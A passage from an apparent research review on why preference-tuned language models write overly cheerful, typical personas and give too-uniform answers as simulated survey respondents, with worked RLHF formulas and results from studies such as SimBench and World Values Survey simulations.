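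Readers found the two sets equally believable. People can notice that a persona is too positive and still believe such a person could exist. A marketing team that finds a few simulated customers lifelike has therefore learned little about whether the sample leaves out people like Henriette.

### People also present themselves well

Human self-descriptions are also a biased record of hardship, because what people mention depends on what they are asked. Four of the six questions that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked were about aspirations, defining traits, values and skills. Someone who has just lost their home has little reason to mention it when a stranger asks about their skills.

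The survey conditions also discouraged long accounts of personal troubles. The researchers asked for at least 500 words per question, but the whole survey took at most 30 minutes and paid $5. Few people can write 3,000 words in that time, so many answers were probably much shorter.

In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) argue more generally that different situations bring out different identities in the same person. A woman might write about her career for a paid study, about pain on a forum for disabled people, and about discrimination in an interview on racism. None of these texts alone would show how large a part hardship plays in her life.

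The models' answers were more cheerful than the participants' answers to the same questions. If the participants were hiding their troubles, the models' texts are even further from people's actual lives than the sentiment scores suggest. Readers in Lazik and colleagues' study also rated GPT-4o's personas as more positive than those by human writers, who were inventing other people and had no need to make themselves look good.

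The objection applies more strongly to the claim that the models exaggerate adversity in the lives of minorities. Black participants wrote less about resilience than the models did, but the study did not include questions about discrimination. It shows that the models' stories do not resemble what people write about themselves when asked these questions, but not that the struggles are rarer than the stories imply.

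The Reddit posts have the opposite problem, because they probably contain more distress than disabled people's lives as a whole. The models were more positive than both sets of human texts, although one set is likely to understate hardship and the other to overstate it. To measure how much hardship the personas leave out, researchers could ask the same people for a self-description and a confidential list of recent events, such as debt, illness or the loss of a job, then have the models do both tasks as personas. The lists would show whether the models leave out the events themselves, and the self-descriptions would show how much of the omission matches the tact people ordinarily use when describing themselves.

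## Why preference tuning favours pleasant and typical people

Preference tuning is the usual explanation for why model-written personas are so cheerful and so seldom in unresolved trouble. Raters need only a mild dislike of hardship for this to happen, because preference tuning can mathematically amplify a mild preference into an almost absolute rule. It is harder to show that this explains the personas that models have actually generated, since the text that base models learn from is also skewed.

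### From ratings to a tuned model

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes RLHF as three steps. Suppose a prompt asks for the biography of a 32-year-old woman in Texas. The model writes one version in which she enjoys her job and her family, and another in which she has lost her job and is behind on the rent.

1. **Raters compare the replies.** In this invented example, 60% of raters prefer the cheerful biography and 40% prefer the hard one.

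2. **A reward model learns the raters' choices.** This second model gives each reply y a score r(y), called its reward. Developers train it so that the difference between two rewards predicts how raters will divide:

   P(a rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. A 60–40 split corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.41, and an even split to a difference of zero.

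3. **The language model trains towards high reward.** A penalty holds it near its starting point, which is usually the model after instruction tuning. Training maximises

   average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes reply y, and π(y) is the probability that the model in training writes it. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref and is zero if the two are identical.

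Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to write only the highest-scoring reply, even if it were nonsense that exploited a flaw in the reward model. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. In theory, DPO leads to the same optimum.

### How a 60% majority can remove almost all hardship

When there are two possible replies, Slocum and colleagues prove that the optimal model is

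π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

where p is the share of raters who prefer y. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results for the two replies still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to the power of 10 to 100. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model writes the hard biography 30% of the time. Then

- cheerful: 0.7 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.00423
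- hard: 0.3 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.00003

After rescaling, the hard biography has a probability of about 0.7%. Among 1,000 personas, the number with a hard life falls from 300 to about 7, even though 40% of raters preferred the hard version.

The same calculation for other values shows how much depends on β. Each cell gives the share of hard biographies at the optimum, starting from 30%:

| Raters who prefer the cheerful biography | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
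|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 52% | 28% | 16% | 0.01% |
| 55% | 26% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 60% | 22% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If raters divide evenly, training leaves the share of hard biographies at 30%. The formula therefore amplifies a preference but does not create one.

### What the formula assumes

The formula describes the optimal solution to the training problem, which real training may not reach. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, and the model may not be able to represent the optimum exactly. The proof also assumes that the reward model exactly matches the share of raters who prefer each reply. To extend the result to more than two replies, Slocum and colleagues assume that a single score per reply can explain all the raters' choices. This rules out cycles in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

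The biography example also assumes that all cheerful biographies count as one reply and all biographies of hard lives as another. It assumes that raters compared biographies, whereas preference datasets mostly contain everyday requests to an assistant. Such data would affect personas only if the model extended a learned tendency towards cheerful answers to the lives it invents.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows experimentally that real training moves models in the predicted direction. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. Longer training made that side more dominant in the models' answers. Weakening the penalty in RLHF and DPO made it harder to steer the models towards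 the other side. The shift also appeared on questions about work and family, which were not used in training, and in answers the models wrote in their own words.

The models also became worse at taking the opposing side when prompted to. They often could no longer identify which answer matched the assigned view. If tuning affects hardship the way it affects these values, a researcher who asks a tuned model for personas with harder lives may not get them.

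The training signal in most of these experiments was unanimous, so they do not directly test the 60–40 example. Instruction tuning on one-sided example replies had the same effect, so preference tuning is not the only stage that can cause a skew. But the effect of instruction tuning depends on the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows mathematically that training on example replies has no built-in tendency towards uniform output.

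### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues blame the loss of variety on the KL penalty, which does two jobs with one setting. It can be split into two parts:

−β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

The entropy H(π) is high when the model spreads its probability over many replies, so the first part rewards variety. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the model writes replies that were improbable before preference tuning, so the second part discourages drift. Lowering β to let the model improve therefore also lowers the reward for variety.

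Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety its own weight, α. The optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference tuning. In the biography example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 while β stays at 0.1 increases the share of hard biographies from 0.7% to about 8%. With α at 1, the share is 38%, close to the 40% of raters who preferred the hard version.

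Soft Preference Learning can stop training from exaggerating the majority preference among raters, but the personas would then reflect the distribution of raters' tastes rather than of real lives. If 60% of a population were in hardship but only 40% of raters liked reading about it, the personas would still be too comfortable, because the method cannot add information about the population that the raters did not give.

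To test the method, Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral 7B with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model often gave the doctor the same name and relationship to the patient. Raising the temperature made its stories more varied but filled some of them with non-words. Soft Preference Learning increased variety with much less damage, although quality still fell at high values of α. These tests measured overall variety, not how often people in the stories faced hardship.

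Preserving every disagreement between raters would also preserve their mistakes. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat tests, and much of this disagreement was probably random error. Favouring the majority filters out such errors, but it also removes real differences in taste.

### Do raters prefer cheerful replies?

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, looked for such a preference in two datasets, PRISM and UltraFeedback. Both datasets score each reply instead of recording a choice between two, so they counted replies scored above the midpoint of the scale as preferred and those below it as rejected. Preferred replies were more positive in tone in both datasets, and the gap was larger in PRISM.

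This fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of paired replies would be. A low-scoring reply about a war and a high-scoring reply about a holiday would differ in tone because of their subjects, even if raters had no preference for cheerfulness. The datasets contain 136,742 and 511,728 replies, so even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. An AI model also produced the UltraFeedback scores, so only PRISM provides evidence here about human raters.

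In the other part of the study, Bian and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek play the members of chat groups in 4,400 conversations, and compared these with conversations between people. The models' messages were more positive than people's and contained fewer words of disagreement and negation. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the tone became more cheerful as groups grew beyond five members, possibly because each simulated person was answering messages that were already agreeable.

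Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the other six. o3's tone did not differ significantly from people's on one of the two sets of human conversations. Developers train reasoning models heavily on tasks with checkable answers, where a pleasant tone is not rewarded, so the kind of post-training could affect tone. But reasoning models also write out their thoughts before they reply, which could itself change their tone. Bian and colleagues describe their evidence about the causes as correlational.

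### Raters' liking for familiar text

Raters' preferences could also remove hardship even if raters don't care about tone. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer typical text, which they call typicality bias. They base this on psychological findings that people tend to like things more after seeing them often, and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

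Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for a reply's correctness and its overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and measured how typical each reply was by the probability a base model assigned to its words. Raters tended to give the more typical reply the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, where zero would mean no bias.

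However, equally correct replies can still differ in quality. A typical reply may be clearer or better organised, and raters could reasonably reward it for that. The estimate may therefore include some preference for good writing.

Zhang and colleagues then add the bias to the mathematics of preference tuning. Write t for the weight on typicality and r_true(y) for how good the reply really is:

r(y) = r_true(y) + t × log π_ref(y), plus random error

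The optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × e^(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + t/β

If several replies are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and makes no difference. The model then raises each reply's starting probability to the power γ, which makes common replies more common and rare ones rarer.

Hardship is vulnerable to this because there are so many kinds of it. Imagine a starting model with seven stock cheerful biographies, each of which it writes 10% of the time. It also has thirty hard ones, each of which it writes 1% of the time. One person has lost a job, another a home, a third a child. Together the hard biographies make up 30% of the total. If t equals β, then γ is 2, and the calculation is

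- cheerful: 7 × 0.1² = 0.07
- hard: 30 × 0.01² = 0.003

In this example, the biographies that describe hardship fall to about 4% of the total because the raters prefer familiar kinds of stories, not because they dislike hardship.

Typicality bias strengthens whatever the starting model already writes most often, so it can explain cheerful personas only if cheerful biographies were typical to begin with. If biographies of hard lives were the most typical, the bias would make those more common instead. Likewise, a starting model that mostly generates office workers will generate even fewer cleaners after tuning, unless raters have a separate reason to prefer cleaners.

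Zhang and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the raters' data and argue that it would persist even with a perfect reward model, while Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. The two explanations are compatible, because a small weight β on that penalty magnifies a preference for typical text as well as one for cheerful text.

### The training text as a rival cause

A model could also generate too many comfortable people because its training text is full of them. Bian and colleagues had models invent the members of their chat groups and sorted them into the International Labour Organization's occupational groups. They compared the results with world employment and with how often examples of each kind of job appear in Google's database of books. In this classification, "professionals" include engineers and school teachers, and "elementary" workers include cleaners and labourers.

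| Occupational group | World employment in 2023 | Mentions in books | People invented by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 52.2% | 26.6–62.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | 13.6% | up to 13.5% |
| Elementary and farm workers | 40.2% | 1.7% | 0.7–6.4% |

Professionals and managers together account for over 65% of the occupation mentions in books. Most of the models' skew towards prestigious jobs could therefore come from pretraining text rather than from raters' preferences.

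The comparison with world employment probably exaggerates the models' error. Many of the world's farm workers live in poorer countries, while a model prompted in English is likely to generate a persona from a rich country, where few people farm. Books are also only part of models' training data, and the counts depend on which job titles the researchers searched for. But these problems are unlikely to account for a gap between 40.2% and at most 6.4%.

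Training text can also make a model's tone more positive before any rater has seen its replies. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), models trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, tended to write more positively than Wikipedia about every ethnic group studied. Models trained on HC4, the researchers' own collection, were generally more neutral.

Training text explains the shortage of manual workers among simulated personas better than it explains the shortage of hardship. Books may rarely mention farm labourers, but many people complain online about their health, debts and jobs, as in the Reddit posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected. A base model trained on such posts can write about these troubles, so there must be another reason why tuned models seldom do.

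The two causes are also hard to separate because developers usually build the reward model from a base model too. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examines the scores that ten reward models gave to single words as answers to questions about the best, greatest or worst thing ever. More common words tended to get higher scores from all ten models when the question asked for the best thing, and from seven when it asked for the worst. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. They suspect that the base model's familiarity with common words affects the reward, which would produce a typicality bias that no rater had expressed.

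*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that ten leading reward models favoured words related to different values depending on whether developers had built them from Gemma or Llama. Some of what looks like the raters' taste may therefore come from the base model's pretraining text.

### Comparing base models with tuned ones

The evidence for the claim that preference tuning removes hardship from personas is mostly indirect. The clearest test would be to have a base model and its tuned version write biographies of the same people and count the hardships in each set, but no published study seems to have done this.

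The closest comparison uses fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human-written stories partway through and had four versions of one OLMo 32B model continue them: the base model and versions saved after instruction tuning, after DPO and after further reinforcement learning. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 by writers in workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish. A program labelled the main emotion in each sentence.

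Post-training reduced the share of sentences expressing conflict, and of those expressing surprise and curiosity, while neutral sentences became more common. Other emotions stayed fairly stable. This supports the idea that post-training removes trouble from stories, but not that it makes them more joyful. Post-training may therefore lead more directly to simulated people who have no quarrels or setbacks than to ones who are always delighted.

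Li, Zhu and colleagues do not identify which training data or rewards caused the change. The base model also received only the unfinished story, while the tuned versions received an instruction to continue it. Part of the difference between the base model and the first tuned version may come from that change in the prompt. (The next section takes up measurements after each stage of training.)

According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, with a man called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. *Narrative Flattening* describes the same research as tracing the names, settings and professions that recur in model-written stories to preference data rather than to the base model's training text. This is the best evidence that post-training data can determine what kind of people a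 model invents. However, it concerns stock characters in stories and does not show why debts and illnesses are missing from simulated personas.

Researchers who generate life stories for surveys mostly report their impressions of the stories. Moon and colleagues say that tuned models respond to a request for a life story with "short, evasive and vague answers". Their base model wrote the story about the childhood breakfasts of Kool-Aid and powdered milk. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, extended the method by asking base models a series of interview questions, which produced stories averaging about 2,500 tokens. They found base models expressed a wider range of tone, moral judgement and political leaning than tuned ones. Neither team counted how many stories from each kind of model mention hardship.

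Moon and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same kind of life stories and compared their answers with those of real people in a Pew survey on food and medicine. The Wasserstein distance from the real answers was 0.227 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 0.413 for the tuned version. For Mixtral 8x22B, the distances were 0.247 and 0.472. Two random halves of the real respondents were 0.057 apart. Tuning made the answers much less accurate, but the comparison only tested models answering the survey and didn't measure how tuning affects a model that writes personas.

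The same study includes a rough test of how the choice of model to write the life stories affects survey accuracy. Base models sometimes wrote stories that contradicted the details they were given, so Moon and colleagues used a tuned version of Mixtral to write a second set of stories to match real respondents' age, income and other characteristics. The base model's stories gave more accurate results on all three Pew surveys when the base version of Llama answered, but the tuned model's stories did better on all three when the base version of Mixtral answered. The two sets also differed in how the researchers matched them to real people, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning. Still, it suggests that a tuned model's life story is not always the worse choice for a survey, even if it leaves out some of the hunger and debt.

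## Why simulated respondents give answers that are too alike

Instruction-tuned models often give nearly the same survey answers for personas that differ in age, income and life story. Adding hunger or debt to a persona's life story may therefore change the survey result very little. The first answers to go missing are those at the ends of the scale, such as those of the loneliest or poorest people.

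### Disagreement between groups and within them

Real answers vary for two reasons. People with different backgrounds tend to answer differently, and people with the same background disagree with each other. If V is an answer and B is a background, the total variance is the sum of these two parts:

Var(V) = Var(E[V | B]) + E[Var(V | B)]

The first part measures how much the average answer differs between backgrounds. The second is the average variance in answers among people who share a background.

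In the invented town where renters answered 1 or 3 and owners answered 3 or 5, the variance is 2, of which 1 comes from the gap between renters and owners and 1 from disagreement within each group. If a model answers 2 for every renter and 4 for every owner, it matches each group's true average and the town's average of 3, but the dispersion ratio falls to √(1/2), or about 0.71. No simulated respondent answers 1 or 5, although 25 of the town's adults gave each of those answers.

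In real surveys, the second part can be much larger than the first. Ziaei grouped 462,000 records from the World Values Survey by the persona each person would have received. These personas were about 60 words long and covered age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general values. A predictor that gave each persona the true average answer of the matching people would have a dispersion ratio of about 0.31. Squaring that ratio shows that the personas explain only about a tenth of the variance within a country. The rest is disagreement among people with the same persona, and a model can reproduce it only by giving different answers for the same persona.

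### One persona asked fifty times

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee tested how much a model's answers vary when the same persona is asked the same question repeatedly. They had GPT-4o answer 20 OpinionQA questions as each of five personas, asking each question 50 times per persona at a temperature of 1. All 50 answers were the same for 57 of the 100 persona-question pairs, and one answer came up more than 90% of the time for 80 pairs.

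The researchers then measured how this affects survey results. They put 100 questions to 100 personas, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and compared the combined answers with Pew's results. The average total variation distance was 0.46. It was 0.22 when they instead asked GPT-4o, once per question and without a persona, what percentage of people would choose each option.

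The gap remained when Jang and colleagues repeated the test with personas based on people who had answered each question. The distance was 0.48, so a poor choice of personas does not explain the gap. The advantage of stated percentages is also not limited to familiar topics. On the 25 questions where stated percentages were least accurate, their distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas' answers.

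Answers are also too alike when no opinion is involved. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. With the percentages swapped, it answered B in all 200. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to choose 42, it chose 37 in 52%. The model used the instructions to find the most likely answer, then gave that answer far more often than they called for.

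Reasoning in steps did not solve the problem. The researchers told GPT-4o to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and to answer A if the number was below 0.7. The numbers it picked were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

Newer models differ from one another on these artificial tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 as its random number in all 200 calls and answered A every time on the 70–30 task. GPT-5.4 did much better. Its most common number, 73, came up in only 11% of calls, and it answered A 77% of the time. Jang and colleagues did not put survey questions to either model, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4's personas would also give more varied answers.

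### Why a higher temperature does not help

Raising the temperature looks like an obvious remedy. A model gives each option k a score zₖ, and the temperature T turns the scores into probabilities:

P(k) = e^(zₖ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T), summed over all options j

A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between scores, which makes the probabilities more even. But after tuning, the gaps can be very large. On the 70–30 task, GPT-4o's score for A was 14.75 above its score for B, so at a temperature of 1, A is about 2.5 million times as likely as B. A 70–30 split requires a ratio of 2.33, which would take a temperature of 14.75 / ln(2.33), or about 17. OpenAI allows at most 2, and at that setting A would still be about 1,600 times as likely.

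Rare answers at the ends of a scale are the hardest to recover. Take the earlier question about loneliness, and suppose that for some persona a model scores the answer 3 seven points above 2 and 4, and fourteen points above 1 and 5. These would be the results:

| Temperature | 1 (never) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (always) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.09% | 99.8% | 0.09% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.09% | 2.8% | 94% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
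| 10 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

At a temperature of 2, fewer than one answer in 1,000 is "always". A temperature of 10 would produce a plausible spread, but the setting applies to every token in the model's vocabulary, not just the five answers, so most replies would be gibberish. Temperature also never changes which of two options is more likely, so a model that wrongly scores "never" above "always" will do so at any temperature.

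Raising the temperature also had little effect in experiments, consistent with the arithmetic. On 13 of the Pew questions, raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 reduced the distance only from 0.490 to 0.463. Ziaei tested temperatures from 0 to 1 on two models trained on the World Values Survey. The higher setting changed 3.7% of the first model's answers and raised its dispersion ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. It changed 7.1% of the second model's answers and raised its ratio from 0.62 to 0.65.

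Raising the temperature above the usual setting of 1 also does little to vary answers to factual questions, though a very low temperature makes them more alike. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) collected ten answers to each of 790 questions from a tuned model and counted how often all ten were worded so similarly that they amounted to one answer. This happened on 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, 40% at 1 and 38% at 1.5.

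### Describing a spread without producing it

A tuned model can describe a distribution of answers that it cannot sample from. When it lists answers in one reply, it can adjust each one to those already listed. In separate calls it cannot see its earlier answers, so it gives its most probable answer each time.

Jang and colleagues showed this by asking GPT-4o for lists of different lengths, with answers that followed specified, uneven proportions across five options. With one answer per call, the distance from those proportions was 0.50. It fell to 0.30 for lists of two answers, 0.20 for five and 0.01 for twenty. But the answers in the lists of twenty came in almost the same order every time, so they were not random draws. The model was composing a list with the right proportions, without linking any answer to a persona.

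A researcher could ask the model for each persona's percentages across the possible answers and have a program draw the persona's answer from them. Ziaei tried this with GPT-4o on 2,130 answers from the World Values Survey. The dispersion ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34, so the simulated people disagreed too much, though the Wasserstein-1 distance improved from 0.63 to 0.57. The largest error was on the importance of family, which nearly everyone rates very highly, where the ratio was 2.02. Telling GPT-4o to answer as one randomly chosen person, rather than the most typical one, raised the ratio only to 0.68.

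Jang and colleagues varied the answers of individual personas in a different way, by changing the order of the options and the wording of the question from one call to the next. This reduced the distance to Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. The correlation between the personas' Democratic-Republican gaps and those in Pew's data also rose from 0.57 to 0.68, so the extra variety was not just noise.

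This method works only because the model's answer depends on details that should not matter much. A persona that agrees with one version of a question and disagrees with another has no stable opinion. That may be acceptable for estimating totals, but it is a problem for a company that wants to interview the same simulated customer twice.

### What tuning did to the World Values Survey

Ziaei's main experiment measured how the spread of a model's answers changes as developers train it. The 10,000 human answers came from twelve countries and covered six questions, on subjects such as confidence in the government and whether homosexuality is justifiable. The base model was Llama 3.1 70B, from which the Allen Institute for AI trained the Tulu 3 series, saving a version after each stage of training.

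Instruction tuning removed about half the spread in answers, lowering the dispersion ratio from 1.22 in the base model to 0.59, while raising the share of correct answers by only 0.9 percentage points. Preference tuning then raised the ratio slightly to 0.64, and further reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.60.

Ziaei ran the models at a temperature of zero, so each persona gave a single answer to each question, and all of the spread in these ratios came from differences between personas. The personas justify a ratio of only about 0.31, so many of the differences in the base model's answers must have been spurious or exaggerated. Its answers were also further from those of the individual people than the tuned models' were. Even so, its overall distributions were the most realistic in the study, with a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.52, compared with 0.71 after instruction tuning, because its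 errors about individuals partly made up for the disagreement that one answer per persona leaves out.

Instruction tuning lowered the ratio less for five Western countries (from 1.21 to 0.81) than for the other seven (from 1.22 to 0.43). A company that used such a model to compare Germans with Indonesians would wrongly conclude that Indonesians mostly agree with each other.

Ziaei then trained the preference-tuned version of Tulu 3 on real answers to 15 other questions from the survey. The share of correct answers rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, the highest in the study, and the Wasserstein-1 distance fell from 0.69 to 0.55. But the dispersion ratio also fell, from 0.64 to 0.50. The simulated answers for Britain had 87% of the spread of the human answers, compared with 16% for Ethiopia and 11% for Nigeria.

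Nigeria's figure is too low even for a model that gives each persona one answer. The Nigerian personas contained enough information to support a ratio of about 0.31, so the model's answers did not reflect differences that were in its prompt. The same was true of Ethiopia and Kenya.

When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, all 1,544 personas answered "never", the lowest point on a scale of 1 to 10, while real Kenyans averaged 3.44. GPT-4o's answers to this question also didn't vary. After the same kind of training on the survey, however, a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, gave answers that varied about as much as people's.

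### Mixing in a second model

As a partial remedy, Ziaei replaced a random 5% of the trained model's answers with answers from Qwen 3.5 9B. Ziaei calls Qwen "unaligned", but it is an ordinary instruction-tuned model that was not trained on the survey. On the data held out for this test, the dispersion ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and Nigeria's rose from 0.13 to 0.36. The Wasserstein-1 distance improved slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51, but the share of correct answers fell from 58.3% to 57.0%.

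The higher ratio probably overstates how much real disagreement came back. If a share w of the answers comes from the second model, the variance of the mixture is

(1 − w)σ₁² + wσ₂² + w(1 − w)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two models' average answers and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The last term grows when the models have different averages. Suppose one model always answers 1 and the other always answers 6. With w at 5%, the mixture has a standard deviation of about 1.1, although neither model shows any disagreement at all.

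Qwen alone was a poor simulator, with 39% of its answers correct and a Wasserstein-1 distance of 1.00. Some of the added spread therefore comes from Qwen's errors, so the small improvement in distance is better evidence than the larger rise in the ratio. Mixing in the Llama base model, which had too much spread but the best distance, would have tested more directly whether untuned models can restore the spread that tuning removes.

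### Narrowing in ordinary statistical models

Predictors other than language models can also give answers that are too alike. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey taken after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. Three language models predicted about 600 people's answers to 14 questions from each person's background and answers to 28 other questions. The average dispersion ratio, which is below 1 when predictions vary less than people's real answers, was 0.85 for gpt-oss 120B, 0.84 for Qwen3.5 27B and 0.67 for Gemma 3 27B. It was 0.72 for a random forest, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees. When the language models' safety training was removed, the spread increased in one and decreased in the other two.

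Ku and colleagues conclude that narrowing comes partly from the task. That fits Huang and Lee's test, where an ordinary statistical model, a random forest, also lost some spread. It narrowed most on whether a strong leader should be able to ignore parliament, where its ratio was 0.20, compared with 0.32 to 0.46 for the language models.

But the test was unusually favourable to the language models. Their prompts included the real percentage of the population that chose each answer, which a company replacing its survey with simulated respondents would not have. The models also predicted only 48 to 52% of individuals' answers correctly, compared with 58% for the random forest, so some of the extra variation in their answers was for the wrong people.

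A random forest can give a probability for each answer, so a researcher who wants a realistic sample can draw from those probabilities instead of taking the most likely answer. But in a tuned language model, the probability has often concentrated on one answer, so drawing from it restores very little of the variation.

### Where people agree and where they do not

Narrow predictions do little harm when people mostly agree. SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, shows how much this matters. It tested 45 models, none newer than April 2025, on 20 datasets that include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and ratings of jokes. Each model had to predict how a group of people would divide between the options. The score is

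S = 100 × (1 − TV(human, model) / TV(human, equal shares))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting equal shares for every answer scores 0. In the loneliness example, the simulated answers were 0.30 away from the human ones and equal shares were 0.15 away, so the score would be −100. Hu and colleagues use the average distance for equal shares across the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero.

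Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. They sorted the questions by how evenly people's answers were divided, measured as Shannon entropy divided by its maximum, so 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an even split. On questions where people nearly all agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning lowered the score.

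A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 0.8 when people split about 76 to 24. Most political controversies divide people more evenly, so they fall in the range where tuning tends to hurt. The loneliness question, at about 0.96, is also in that range.

This result is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for base models but stated percentages for tuned ones. When they used token probabilities for tuned models as well, the scores were far lower, and many were well below zero. Some of the gain on consensus questions may therefore come from using stated percentages and not from tuning. The loss on divisive questions is also uncertain, because a base model with nearly even probabilities will match an evenly divided public even if it has learned nothing about that public's opinions.

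SimBench did not ask the tuned models to answer as one person at a time, so the failure that Jang and colleagues found cannot explain the loss. SimBench therefore shows a second weakness, in how tuned models describe a divided population.

Hu and colleagues estimate that, across all questions, tuning still added 4.7 points on average. They attribute a loss of 1.7 points to less even predictions and a gain of 6.5 to everything else, such as following instructions better. Large models benefited most. Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after tuning, and no base model scored above 15.9. Small models often got worse, with OLMo-2 7B falling from 2.6 to −21.4. For estimates of a whole population, the narrower answers that tuning produces are therefore not enough reason to switch to a base model.

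On some subjects, even the best models often did worse than a guess that every answer would be equally common. These included a test of Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate other people, and a set of questions about conspiracy theories. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training keeps models from simulating people with such views. But the models did just as badly at predicting how funny people would find a joke, even though finding a joke funny isn't objectionable. Some of these failures may therefore reflect how hard the answers are to predict.

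### Which stage of training is to blame

Several researchers have measured a model after each stage of its training. Jang and colleagues measured how far OLMo-2 7B's answers were from shares stated in the prompt, such as 70% A and 30% B. Ziaei measured the dispersion ratios already given. Liu used a series of models that starts from Mistral 7B and counted the factual questions on which all ten answers were alike. SimBench covers three sizes of OLMo-2.

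| Series and measure | Base model | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, distance from stated shares (0 is perfect) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Tulu 3, dispersion ratio (1 is perfect) | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B series, questions with ten similar answers | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | not tested |
| OLMo-2 7B, SimBench score | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
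| OLMo-2 13B, SimBench score | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| OLMo-2 32B, SimBench score | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Results were worse after instruction tuning in every row. The SimBench rows are weaker evidence that tuning is the cause, because the method of reading answers from the model also changes between the base and tuned models. Jang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by adding different fractions of the weight changes from instruction tuning to the base Qwen2.5 7B model, with the same prompt throughout. The distance from the stated shares rose steadily, from 0.20 with none of the tuning to 0.29 with half and 0.46 with all of it.

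More training alone does not have this effect. Another version of Qwen2.5 7B, trained on trillions of additional tokens other than instructions and replies, followed the stated shares about as well as the base model (0.17 and 0.20).

Answers can become too alike even without preference tuning. Jang and colleagues tested the tuned version of Mistral 7B, which, according to its developers, was trained on example replies without RLHF. Its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. The formula that turns a 60% preference into a near-certainty therefore cannot fully explain why answers are too alike.

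The likely reason is that instruction data usually contains one reply to each request. Suppose a share a of the example replies to some question choose option A, and the model gives A a probability of p. Training minimises

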